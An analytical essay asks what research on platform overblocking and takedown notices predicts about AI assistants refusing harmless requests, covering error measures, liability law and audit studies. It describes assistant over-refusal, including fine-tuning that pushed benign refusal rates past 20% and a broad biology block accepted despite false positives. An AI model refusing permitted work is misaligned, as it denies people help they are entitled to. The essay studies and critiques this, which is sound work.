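# What evidence on content moderation overblocking predicts for AI assistant refusals

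## What overblocking and refusals are, and how their errors are counted

Content moderation means finding and acting on users' material that breaks the law or a service's own rules. Social networks, search engines, marketplaces and web hosts all do it, and all make mistakes. One such mistake is overblocking, in which a service removes or blocks material that is lawful and within its rules. *Facts and Where to Find Them* (Keller and Leerssen, 2020) collects examples, including cases where platforms took down videos of police brutality in Ecuador and press coverage of fraud investigations in the United States.

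AI assistants, the chat programs built on large language models, make a comparable mistake. A refusal is an assistant's failure to do what the user asked. The assistant may decline openly, dodge the task or be stopped by a filter. Many refusals are right, but over-refusal means refusing a request that is lawful and harmless by the standard of the test being used. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program that uses a violent word.

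Researchers have measured overblocking for more than twenty years, while the over-refusal tests that Lu and colleagues use date from 2023 or later. In both settings a private company makes a very large number of decisions, often by machine, about what people may publish or obtain, so the older evidence might predict something about the newer systems. How much it predicts depends on how similar the two processes are and on whether their error figures measure the same thing, which they often do not.

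### From a post to an appeal

A removal begins when someone complains about content a user has already posted, or when the service's own software flags it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online intermediaries that has applied in full since February 2024, regulates much of what happens next. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) describes the steps. A complaint about illegal content, or "notice", should give the content's location, explain why it is illegal, identify the complainant (except for certain sexual offences against children) and include a statement of good faith. The service must then reach a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective" decision.

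A service that restricts a post must give the author a statement of reasons, explaining what it did and why. It must do the same when it demotes a post in its rankings, cuts off payments or suspends an account. The author can appeal within the company and then seek out-of-court dispute settlement, where a certified independent body reviews the decision but can't bind the service. If the service leaves the post up, complainants can appeal too. Small firms and plain web hosts must explain their decisions but don't have to offer these appeals.

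How companies review removal requests depends a great deal on their size. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield's 2016 study of US copyright complaints, which Keller and Leerssen draw on, found that smaller companies generally had three or fewer people handling notices and read each one. Google's web search received more than 108 million removal requests in the study's six months. Some large platforms had no one review most of their automated notices.

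### The laws behind removals

Most of the legal background concerns safe harbours, which protect a service from liability for its users' material, often on condition that it removes an item after notice. The most detailed example is Section 512 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which sets up notice and takedown for copyright. The service keeps its protection by removing material after a complaint, and the user who posted it can file a "counter-notice".

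Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 has no such condition. *Design Principles for Intermediary Liability Laws* (van Hoboken and Keller, 2019) describes it as shielding services from liability for what others say, except in matters of intellectual property, sex trafficking and federal crimes, and from liability for their own decisions to take down lawful speech.

The EU has conditionally exempted hosts from liability for illegal content since its e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) keeps that exemption. A host is exempt until it knows of the illegal content, and stays exempt if it then acts quickly. Under the DSA, a notice creates that knowledge only if a diligent provider could see the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Husovec stresses that the DSA contains no duty to remove content on notice. The drafters considered one but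 rejected it because they feared services would delete anything doubtful. Breaches of the DSA's other duties can bring fines of up to 6% of annual revenue, according to Keller and Barata in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

Germany went further in 2017 with its Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which gave social networks 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal content and seven days for other illegal content. The DSA now stops member states from setting such time limits.

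All these regimes concern material from users, whereas an assistant's answer comes from the company's own system. The process that leads to a refusal also begins well before a user types a request.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

Refusals of harmless requests start in training. One common method, supervised fine-tuning, adjusts a model to imitate example answers. Lu and colleagues used it to train three small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers and 1,000 harmful requests with polite refusals. A model that learns to refuse one request also becomes more likely to refuse others that it represents similarly, and these models represented harmful requests much like harmless ones that only sounded harmful. Refusal rates for both therefore rose together, and the rate for the harmless requests passed 20%. Because the models were small,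 the result illustrates a mechanism but is poor evidence about the rate in current commercial assistants.

Developers also write down what they want refused. In its public Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion", a limited answer that leaves out the dangerous part. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) separates hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults, which developers and users can change. A hard rule forbids helping someone make a bomb. By default, a model will not insult its user, but it should if the user asks for a roast.

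Refusals can also come from the instructions of the operator, the business that builds a product on the model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, presumably to avoid seeming to predict delays. A passenger who asks about a storm gets a refusal and may not be able to see the instruction that caused it.

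Some filters work outside the model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once alongside a conversation, each a smaller or specially adapted model that looks for one type of violation. When a classifier flags something, the system can give the main model extra instructions to steer its reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Repeated violations can lead to warnings and, in severe cases, loss of the account.

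A filter can also send a request to another model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, it blocked almost all biology questions and rerouted them to a less capable model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected many false positives among legitimate users and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In its evaluation of Fable 5, Anthropic also reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. These statements can both be true because they cover different subjects and different layers of the system, but the low rates don't reflect what a biologist using Fable 5 at launch would have experienced.

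### Four measures of error

Any system that blocks things, whether it handles posts or requests, sorts them into four groups.

| | Deserves blocking | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | A: correct block | B: wrongful block |
| Let through | C: miss | D: correct pass |

The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the system blocks, B / (B + D). Precision is the share of blocked items that deserve blocking, A / (A + B), so one minus precision is the share of blocks that are wrong. Recall is the share of items deserving a block that the system blocks, A / (A + C). The base rate is the share of all items that deserve blocking, (A + C) / (A + B + C + D), and is a property of the material, not the system.

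People often confuse the false positive rate with one minus precision. Both start with the number of acceptable items blocked, but the false positive rate divides it by all acceptable items, while one minus precision divides it by all blocked items. When few items deserve blocking, most of a system's blocks can be wrong even if its false positive rate is very low.

Very few studies fill all four cells. A platform that publishes its removals reports the sum of A and B, but not each count separately. An over-refusal test that uses only harmless prompts fills B and D, so it can give a false positive rate but cannot give precision.

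### Three ways to arrive at 30 percent

Suppose one study finds 30% of complaints doubtful, a platform reports that 30% of appeals succeeded, and a model refuses 30% of a benchmark's test prompts. These percentages are not directly comparable because they have different denominators, and only the last is one of the four measures above.

The complaint figure describes the complaints a platform receives, before it acts on them. Urban and colleagues' best-known figure is of this kind, and it shows that 28% of the notices sent to Google web search rested on questionable legal claims. Calculating the share of wrongful removals from such a figure also requires knowing which complaints the platform granted. If a platform receives 100 complaints, 30 of them doubtful, and rejects 20 of the doubtful ones while granting the rest, it makes 80 removals, of which 10, or 12.5%, are doubtful. If it granted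 every complaint, the doubtful share would be 30%, but some of those doubtful removals might still be correct.

The reversal rate on appeal measures errors only among the removals that people contest. Keller and Leerssen report that users typically file counter-notices against well below 1% of copyright claims. If a platform makes 100,000 removals, receives 100 appeals and reverses 30, then 30% of appeals succeed, but the known errors are 0.03% of removals, and nobody has reviewed the other 99,900 again. The error rate for all removals could be lower than 30%, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. It could also be as high or higher, because wronged users may not know that they can appeal. Some appeals may also come from complainants who wanted a post removed, and decisions in their favor are evidence of too little removal.

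The benchmark figure is a real false positive rate, but only for prompts chosen because they are hard. XSTest, one of the benchmarks that Lu and colleagues use, has 250 prompts that experts wrote and checked to make sure they sound harmful but are not. If one in two hundred everyday requests were that tricky, a 30% refusal rate on them would affect 0.15% of all requests.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early Anthropic data from real use, in which more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to another model. The remaining sessions, under 5%, include both justified and wrongful blocks, so that share is not an error rate. The data also counts sessions rather than requests, and one session may contain many requests, just as one copyright notice may list many web addresses. Readers must also decide whether an answer from a weaker model counts as a refusal.

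### Wrong by which standard

Counting errors requires someone to judge whether each item should have been blocked or refused, and the measures are only as reliable as that judgment. The three standards in use are the law, the service's own rules, and human rights norms.

If a network that bans nudity removes a lawful nude photograph, the removal is correct under the network's rules but an error if judged by the law alone. The choice of standard affects the error count because platforms mostly enforce their own rules. Husovec cites a count by Ben Wagner in which 95.67% of deletions were based on terms of service and 4.33% on legal compliance. Some of the material deleted under terms of service was surely illegal too, but a platform has little need to check the law when its own rules already justify removal. The definition of overblocking given above covers only material that is both lawful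 and within the platform's rules, so it excludes the nude photograph and produces a lower count than the law alone would.

Both standards can be hard to apply. The law varies by country, and Husovec mentions religious blasphemy and the promotion of abortion services as things that one EU state may prohibit and another allow. Legality can also depend on facts that a platform cannot check, such as whether a harsh restaurant review is true. House rules are hard for outsiders to apply because the working versions are confidential. According to instructions leaked from Facebook, moderators were to treat "Someone should shoot Trump" as a credible threat but not "Let's beat up fat kids", a distinction that few people would have guessed from the published rules. Even specialists disagree. Critics disputed how Urban and colleagues had classified notices, and a Washington conference audience reached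 no consensus on a series of difficult takedown decisions that two experts presented.

A removal can be correct under both other standards and still violate human rights norms. Under the test that Van Hoboken and Keller summarise, a restriction on speech must be necessary, proportionate and provided for by law. Husovec considers a national ban on depicting homosexual relationships. A platform that removes such material has applied the national statute correctly, but if the statute violates the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, the material is not "illegal content" under the DSA.

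Counts for assistants have the same weakness, and here the developer often sets the standard. Anthropic's article on biology safeguards describes blocked questions from legitimate users as false positives, even though the company had blocked them on purpose. For the successor model, Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", while acknowledging that its classifiers still block some benign uses out of caution. Under that definition, deliberately blocking a harmless question does not count as an error. A developer could therefore lower its false positive rate by widening what it intends to block, without answering any more requests. This is a reason to check the definition before inferring a trend from such figures. It is not evidence that Anthropic has done this, and the company also reports that it changed the safeguards themselves.

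### Judging an answer that nobody wrote

An assistant's errors are harder to judge than a platform's, because a platform removes existing speech while an assistant declines to write something new. After a copyright complaint, a researcher can often open the disputed page and decide whether the complaint was justified. Researchers can do this on a large scale with the Lumen database, an archive of takedown notices at Harvard, because the material a notice identifies is often still online at its original address. Upload filters resemble assistant refusals more closely, since they stop a file before anyone else sees it, but there is still a file to inspect.

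A refusal leaves a request but no answer to evaluate. Whether the answer would have done harm depends on who was asking and how the assistant would have written it, since a careful answer to an alarming question may be quite safe. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. They conclude that the assistant should help, with care, unless the context makes the claim implausible, though they concede that the assistant cannot verify the claim and that the answer could hurt someone at risk. A nurse and someone who only claims to be one can send identical requests, and a benchmark that stores only the text has to label both the same way.

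## Why liability rewards removal, and how far AI developers share the incentive

A service that receives a complaint about a post rarely knows for certain whether the post is unlawful. It may leave up an unlawful post or remove a lawful one, and in most legal systems only the first error can lead to damages or a fine. A short calculation shows how strongly this imbalance favors removal and what would have to be true for an AI developer to face the same incentive.

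### The arithmetic of removal

Let p be the chance that an item is unlawful, L the expected cost to the service of leaving an unlawful item up, and B the value the service loses by removing a lawful one. L already allows for the fact that many unlawful posts never lead to a lawsuit. Leaving the item up has an expected cost of pL, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Removal is cheaper when pL > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to:

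p > B / (B + L)

If B is 1 and L is 99, the threshold is 1/100, so the service does best to remove anything with more than a 1% chance of being unlawful. Given 1,000 posts that each have a 2% chance, it would remove them all, and about 980 would be lawful. If B rises to 10, the threshold rises to 10/109, or about 9%, and the service would keep all 1,000 posts up. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to B, so it stays the same if both grow tenfold.

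A service can behave this way without being careless or hostile to speech. In a post on the law blog Balkinization, Husovec calls it a "rational bias towards over-removal". B is low because it counts only the service's own loss, not what the author and readers lose. Ardia (2010), in *Free Speech Savior or Shield for Scoundrels*, adds that one more customer brings in little revenue while a legal defense is expensive, so removal is almost always cheaper than contesting even a meritless claim.

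The simple formula understates that last problem, because lawful posts can lead to lawsuits too. If leaving up a lawful post costs the service an expected D in legal defense, then B − D replaces B in the threshold. If D exceeds B, the service saves money by removing a post it knows is lawful.

Human review could prevent both kinds of mistake, at a cost of R per item. If we generously assume that the reviewer is always right, review is cheapest only when R is less than both pL and (1 − p)B. Removal without review is cheapest when (1 − p)B is the smallest of the three amounts. With L at 99 and R at 2, the best choices are as follows.

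| Value of a lawful item to the service | Leave up without review | Review | Remove without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 1 | p below 1% | never | p above 1% |
| B = 10 | p below 2% | p from 2% to 80% | p above 80% |

If B is 1, a service won't spend 2 on reviewing a post to avoid losing 1, so nobody looks at it. If B is 10, reviewing most doubtful posts is worthwhile. Keller's *Internet Platforms* describes the low-value case, in which a platform saves money by taking accusations at face value instead of paying a lawyer or even a minimum-wage employee to review them.

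Safe harbours work by changing L. Under a notice-and-takedown law, L is close to zero until someone complains, then rises sharply. Section 230 keeps the legal part of L close to zero for most claims even after a complaint. Platforms under Section 230 still remove a lot of content because L also includes lost business. Keller recalls that advertisers threatened to leave YouTube in 2017 over hateful and extremist videos, and that YouTube changed its policies almost overnight.

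### Where the idea comes from

This reasoning predates the internet. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Los Angeles bookseller under an ordinance that punished keeping obscene books for sale, even if the seller did not know what was in them. In a passage that Ardia quotes, the Court reasoned that a seller facing this liability would stock only books he had inspected, so that "the bookseller's burden would become the public's burden". This is the problem of R, since a shop without the capacity to read every book would drop the ones it had not read.

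*Zeran v. America Online* (1997) applied similar reasoning to online services. An anonymous AOL user posted ads for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. The ads listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran argued that AOL was liable because he had told it about the posts. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim. It reasoned that a service liable for publishing messages, but never for removing them, would tend to remove whatever people complained about, defamatory or not.Holding services liable once they are notified would therefore increase L without increasing B.

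Legal scholars call it collateral censorship when one party suppresses another's lawful speech for fear of liability. Michael Meyerson used the term in the 1990s, and Jack Balkin developed the idea. In a 2009 article that Ardia quotes, Balkin contrasts online intermediaries with book publishers and newspapers, which have a stake in their authors' work and so a reason to defend it. Felix Wu argued similarly in 2011 that an intermediary gains less from speech than the speaker does, so the same liability suppresses more speech when it falls on the intermediary.

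Reinier Kraakman warned in 1984 that intermediaries facing more liability would charge high risk premiums and might stop serving small or risky firms. *Holding Platforms Liable*, a more recent formal model by Xinyu Hua and Kathryn Spier, finds that platform liability can reduce harm when the wrongdoers themselves cannot pay, but that the best amount of liability may be less than the full harm. Husovec's Balkinization post proposes charging platforms small fees for wrongful removals. In the example above, an expected fee of 9 per wrongful removal would raise B from 1 to 10.

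### The same formula for an AI developer

For an assistant, p is the chance that a request would lead to a harmful or unlawful answer, L is the developer's expected cost if it does, and B is the value the developer loses by refusing a harmless request.

B may well be larger for an AI developer than for a platform. The person refused is often a paying customer, who notices at once and can switch to a competitor. When a platform removes a post, the author usually pays nothing and most would-be readers never learn it existed. In Balkin's terms, a developer resembles a newspaper more than a web host, because it sells answers.

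But a single answer is worth very little to the developer. Suppose a subscriber brings in $200 a year and one wrongful refusal in a thousand leads to a cancellation. B is then 20 cents. B is lower if the user is on a free plan or every competitor refuses the same thing.

L can be very large. A 2026 Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of real people, sets penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use (MPR News, 2026). Even if only one unlawful use in a thousand led to the full penalty, L would be $500. With B at 20 cents, the developer would do best to refuse any type of image request in which more than about one in 2,500 was unlawful, which could include a lot of ordinary photo editing. The AI company xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, sued to stop the law, making the collateral censorship argument that it would abridge users' free-speech rights.

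Developers also fear harms that no court could remedy. Anthropic justified its broad block on biology questions by the risk of catastrophe. The formula predicts such a block when L is enormous, regardless of liability law.

A complaint identifies which of a platform's billions of posts to review and usually raises p well above 1%, whereas an assistant has to decide before anyone has complained. Most requests to an assistant are plainly innocent, so even a very cautious threshold lets most of them through. Competitors and people with something to hide cannot send false notices about a question nobody has asked yet, but they can complain about answers the assistant has already given, which matters for defamation.

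The largest difference may be that training sets one policy for everyone. Suppose 1,000 people send an assistant the same question and five of them intend harm, so that p is 0.5%. With B at 1 and L at 99, the developer answers them all. If L rises to 299, the threshold drops to about 0.33% and the developer refuses them all, including the 995 who mean no harm. A human reviewer's takedown affects one item, but platforms have a similar problem with automated filters, which can turn "a one-time mistake into an every-time mistake", as Keller puts it. But a developer can also spread the cost of a more careful policy over all its users. Spending a million dollars to tell two kinds of request apart comes to a tenth of a cent per request over a billion requests, which is less than a platform pays someone to read each complaint.

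An assistant can also give a partial answer, such as the "safe completion" in OpenAI's Model Spec. Suppose a partial answer keeps 80% of the full answer's value and removes 90% of the expected harm. With B at 1 and L at 99, it has the lowest expected loss when p is between about 0.2% and 7.5%. Refusal is best only above 7.5%, compared with 1% under the simple rule. These figures are invented, but any reasonably good partial answer will shrink the range in which refusal is best.

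### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

The size of L in the United States depends partly on whether Section 230 protects what an assistant writes. The statute covers information "provided by another information content provider". Villanueva (2026) points out in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the statute also defines such a provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. The main argument against protection is that the developer trains the model and the model composes the sentence, so the sentence does not come from someone else.

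The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes a legal analysis by a scholar named Shaheen, who concludes that Section 230's wording shields generative AI because outputs stem from what users type. Shaheen also thinks this result is harmful, and would make protection depend on taking precautions. Jess Miers, a law professor, argued in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023) that the statute covers ChatGPT and should, while acknowledging that the two members of Congress who co-wrote the law had suggested otherwise. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch has also suggested that the statute would not cover chatbots, according to GZERO Media.

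By 2026, Miers was describing chatbots as "expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers" (Reason, *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, 2026). That description helps a developer claim free-speech protection for a chatbot's output, but makes it harder to attribute that output to "another" provider. Miers still opposes a blanket exclusion because, Hiroki reports, it could also remove protection from the ranking, sorting and editing of other people's material.

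Eugene Volokh, another law professor, objects to immunity because a person defamed by a chatbot would have nobody to sue if neither the developer nor anyone else counted as the speaker, Reason reports. This objection is strong when the model invents the false statement. It is weaker when a user deliberately gets the model to write something defamatory and then publishes it, because the user remains liable.

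Older cases leave room for partial immunity. In a decision Villanueva describes, the website Roommates.com lost its immunity for a questionnaire that made users answer discriminatory questions but kept it for an open comments box. By analogy, an assistant that only retrieves news reports could count as a neutral tool, but one that writes its own verdict on whether a video is real probably could not.

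Courts have begun to draw a similar line for generative features. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) collects several rulings from the federal court for the Northern District of California. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), the court held that the platform did not lose its Section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), it rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because the company's AI tools had allegedly contributed to the text of fraudulent advertisements. Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs later lost on securities-law grounds. Neither case concerned a chatbot's answer, and in August 2026 Crowell & Moring still described how the statute applies to chatbots as a question courts had not yet decided.

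One reason is that courts have largely decided chatbot cases under product liability, negligence and defamation law, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge let claims over a chatbot's alleged harm to a minor go ahead, finding that the company plausibly owed a duty of care. This kind of claim has no close equivalent in notice and takedown, because the injured person is the user. The same person may therefore increase B as a customer and L as an injured party.

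In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT, partly because no reasonable reader would have taken the statements as fact given OpenAI's warnings, and partly because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors. If other courts agree, a developer can lower L with warnings and better accuracy, without refusing requests.

They may not agree. In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the activist Robert Starbuck's claim that Google's AI tools invented sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions against him (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication to others or "actual malice", meaning knowledge that a statement was false or reckless disregard for its truth. It did not raise Section 230. The judge left the effect of any warnings for later and held that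 Starbuck's earlier complaints to Google could support a finding of actual malice. The judge decided only whether the claims are possible, so the ruling is weak evidence about who will win. But it suggests that a complaint can raise L for a chatbot much as a notice does for a platform.

In another case against Google, the company Wolf River Electric says that defamation cost it $24.7 million in 2024 alone, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* describes a White House framework recommending that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models. This would limit some of developers' legal exposure, but it would not obviously cover statements a model invents unprompted.

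Platforms' protection is weakening as well. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon (*section 230*, 2026) regard early dismissal of bad cases as the law's main benefit, so the ruling matters for D even where the platform would eventually win. Litigation was already slow. In the 184 decisions that Ardia studied, courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defense, and more than a third of claims survived it.

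### Whether EU exemptions cover generated text

On May 28, 2026, a Munich regional court considered whether the EU's hosting exemption covers generated text. The case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Two summaries had linked a German publishing business to subscription scams. PPC Land reports that the first source the summaries cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the business.

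According to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, Google argued that it only displayed third-party data automatically and so could be liable only after learning of an obvious violation. German courts had long treated search engines this way, but the Munich court refused to extend that treatment to the AI summaries. It held that the summaries were Google's own content, outside the DSA's hosting exemption, because they had their own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court also shared Volokh's concern about victims, since the publishers could not sue the source websites for statements those websites had never made.

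The court rejected two other defenses. It held that Google could not claim the lighter duties search engines had enjoyed, because the internet would be unusable without search engines but people can manage without AI summaries. Google also could not rely on readers to check the links, since the summaries read as complete answers and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each repetition.

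Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees German courts converging. A Hamburg court applied personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication in September 2025, and a court in Hamm based similar liability on unfair-competition law in May 2026. A Frankfurt court accepted liability in principle but dismissed the case before it because the summary was not false, PPC Land reports. The courts' agreement is still provisional. The Munich decision is a preliminary injunction that does not bind other courts, as The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* notes, and Google told Connor that it would appeal. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The Munich judges also left open whether a duty to check might begin only after a complaint, which would bring back much of the incentives of notice and takedown.

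On present evidence, developers have less legal protection for generated text than platforms have for users' posts, so L is probably higher for developers. But the defamation cases concern false statements about identifiable people and companies. They give a developer reason to improve accuracy, or to refuse questions about a person who has complained. They do little to explain why an assistant would refuse a question about stopping a computer program.

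### When platform findings should carry over

The formula suggests five conditions under which evidence about platforms should predict how assistants behave.

1. **The developer loses much more from a harmful answer than from a wrongful refusal.** The ratio of L to B has to be high, as it is for platforms. If so, new fines or lawsuits should increase refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful ones.
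2. **A complaint or an alarm singles out the request.** Findings about removal after complaints should apply best to answers about named people and companies, and to copyrighted text, because someone has a reason to complain. For most other requests, upload filters are the better comparison.
3. **Telling harmless requests from harmful ones is expensive or impossible.** Identical messages from a nurse and an impostor meet this condition. A harmless question with a violent word in it does not, so better training should reduce those refusals even if L stays high.
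4. **Wrongly refused users have little effect on the developer.** Platforms hear from very few of the people whose posts they remove. If refused customers cancel, or developers measure over-refusal and compete to lower it, B rises and refusals should fall over time.
5. **Refusing is the cheapest precaution available.** Where warnings, corrections or partial answers reduce the expected harm at less cost, a developer under legal pressure should use those first, and a count of outright refusals would miss much of its response.

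## Lawful material removed after complaints

If removing a post costs a service less than checking a complaint about it, baseless complaints should often succeed. Researchers have tested this in two ways. Some sent services complaints they knew to be baseless and recorded how often they succeeded. Others examined real complaints to see how many made weak legal claims. Estimating the number of wrongful removals requires both figures.

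### Baseless complaints sent as a test

In 2003, Ahlert, Marsden and Yung set up one website in the United States and one in the United Kingdom, both containing a passage on press freedom from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which has long been out of copyright. The site opened with a statement that the text was "freely available throughout the web", according to EDRi's *Study* (2004), a news item from a network of European digital rights groups. The researchers then complained to the companies hosting the sites. The British host removed the passage without question, according to an annotated list of studies from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. The American host first asked for the formal statements that the DMCA requires, some under penalty of perjury. Because the test covered only one host in each country, the difference could equally come from the countries' laws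 or from the companies themselves.

In *The Multatuli Project*, a study for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, Nas (2004) also sent false copyright complaints to ten Dutch hosts. The complaints concerned a text by Multatuli, a nineteenth-century Dutch writer whose work had been out of copyright since 1957. They came from a free Hotmail account in the name of a supposed legal adviser. Seven hosts removed the text, one of them within three hours. One of the other three never replied to any of the four emails it received, according to EDRi's *7 of 10 NL providers remove public domain text*, so the text may have survived there only because nobody read the complaint.

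The most detailed test comes from India, where rules introduced in April 2011 required online services to act on complaints within 36 hours. Dara (2011), in *Intermediary Liability in India*, sent flawed complaints to seven prominent services and judged that six removed too much.

One was a search engine. Dara complained about three websites on gambling but named only their home pages. The company's lawyers replied that the rules did not apply to search engines, but the company still removed every page of all three sites, more than 2,000 on each. One site published only papers on the mathematics of gambling. The other two offered gambling, so some of the removed pages may have been illegal, but they also had sections for games of skill such as chess.

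Two news sites deleted more comments than Dara had complained about. On one, Dara objected to one reader's comment about the campaign for a separate state of Telangana, and the site deleted all 15 comments under the article. On the other, Dara objected to a comment that welcomed legal sports betting, and the site deleted it and the seven comments below it, some of which opposed betting.

The second site also received a complaint about its own article on the same subject, and it defended the article as "containing the viewpoints expressed on a public issue". Balkin's contrast between publishers and intermediaries would predict this, since the site had a stake in its own journalism and very little in its readers' comments. Dara similarly concludes that services focus their limited legal effort on the material that matters most to them commercially. The comparison is imperfect because the takedown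 rules did not cover the site's own articles.

Only a shopping site rejected Dara's complaint outright. He had claimed that a brand of diapers could "harm minors" by causing rashes, and the site's lawyers called the complaint frivolous and threatened to sue. The site had a financial reason to resist, since product listings earn it money, but this was also the least plausible of the complaints.

One of the six companies had rejected Dara's complaint in writing, but the links still disappeared from its search results. Dara later heard that this company might have been buying its results from another search engine in the test, which had removed the same links. If so, only five of the six companies chose to remove material themselves.

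These three tests covered 19 companies, which were not chosen at random. Even if Nas's ten hosts had been a random sample, seven removals out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The tests establish that several kinds of services, in several countries, removed lawful material because a stranger complained, but they cannot show how often this happens in practice, because that depends on how many real complaints are baseless.

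### Real complaints checked afterwards

The first large audit, by Urban and Quilter in 2006, covered 876 notices sent to the Lumen archive between January 2002 and August 2005. In 31% of them the copyright claim was in serious doubt, for example because the copying might have been fair use, the US exception for purposes such as criticism and teaching. Nearly 10% lacked something the DMCA requires. More than half involved disputes between competitors, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society.

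Ten years later, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) repeated the exercise in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, after software had taken over most of the work. They took all 288,675 notices in Lumen from May to October 2013, counted each web address as a separate request, and drew a random sample of 1,826 from the resulting 108,331,663 requests. Trained law students compared the work each sender claimed to own with the material the sender wanted removed, and the lead researchers checked samples of their coding. Google helped pay for the study, though Urban and colleagues state that it had no say in the methods or results.

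In 4.2% of the requests, the material plainly did not match the work it was said to infringe. Many of these mistakes came from software matching common words. A British music trade body, acting for the singer Usher, asked Google to remove a link to a film called *The House of Usher*. An agent for the television network HBO, looking for copies of its series *Girls*, reported an episode of *New Girl*. Other errors had no visible explanation, such as a complaint about HBO's *Newsroom* that listed an e-book in Dutch. Across the full archive, a rate of 4.2% implies about 4.5 million such requests, with a margin of error from 2 million to 7 million.

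Many more requests had weaknesses that would have justified a closer look. In 15.4%, the sender may not have met the DMCA's requirements, usually because the address led to a page listing many works and it was hard to tell which one the sender meant. Possible fair use, such as remixes and cover versions, was involved in 7.3%, and 2.3% concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark. Some requests had several problems, but counting each request once, 28.4% were open to question. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version of the work, gives a figure of 31%.

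Nearly all of these requests came from professional senders working for the music, film and pornography industries. To see how ordinary people use the system, Urban and colleagues drew a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, where most senders were individuals and small businesses. One woman, whom they call Ella Miller, had sent 52.9% of the sample. She was in a dispute over modeling photographs and was mostly trying to remove forum and blog posts she considered defamatory or abusive. Copyright law does not cover defamation or abuse, however justified her complaints may have been.

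| Share of requests | Main sample | Image search | Image search without Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to question for any reason | 28.4% | 70.2% | 36.8% |
| Not really about copyright | 2.3% | 60% | 15.1% |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | – | 11.6% |
| Possible failure to meet the DMCA's requirements | 15.4% | – | 2.9% |

The image-search requests were less likely than those in the main sample to misidentify the work, but more likely to rest on a bad claim and to threaten someone's speech. Over two-thirds of the main sample pointed to file-sharing sites and search tools for finding pirated files. Excluding Miller's requests, about a quarter of the image-search requests pointed to social media and about a sixth to personal websites or blogs. More than half of the possible fair uses were on news sites.

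These figures mainly describe Google, which received 99.4% of the notices in the archive. Its web search accounted for 99.8% of the requests. Few other companies send their notices to Lumen, and Google left out those for YouTube. Urban and colleagues say the results cannot be generalized to all notices, so a small web host that received 100 complaints could not assume that 28 were doubtful. Unlike a host, a search engine removes only a link and leaves the page online, and the law does not require it to tell the page's owner.

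The count probably also misses some problems. In 26% of the main sample, the reviewers could not examine the material properly, often because it had disappeared. They assumed these requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld repeat requests and some of the faxed, mailed and emailed notices it had rejected.

A single sender can distort the results of a large audit. Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, in a 2018 study summarized by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, examined requests to Google about 9,890 addresses on Israeli websites. Two-thirds of the requests had nothing to do with copyright, and most of those came from one person trying to protect a reputation. Of the requests that did concern copyright, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% probably did not. The 5% figure is therefore a better guide to the accuracy of ordinary copyright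 owners, although the two-thirds figure is the right one for measuring the burden of improper requests on Google.

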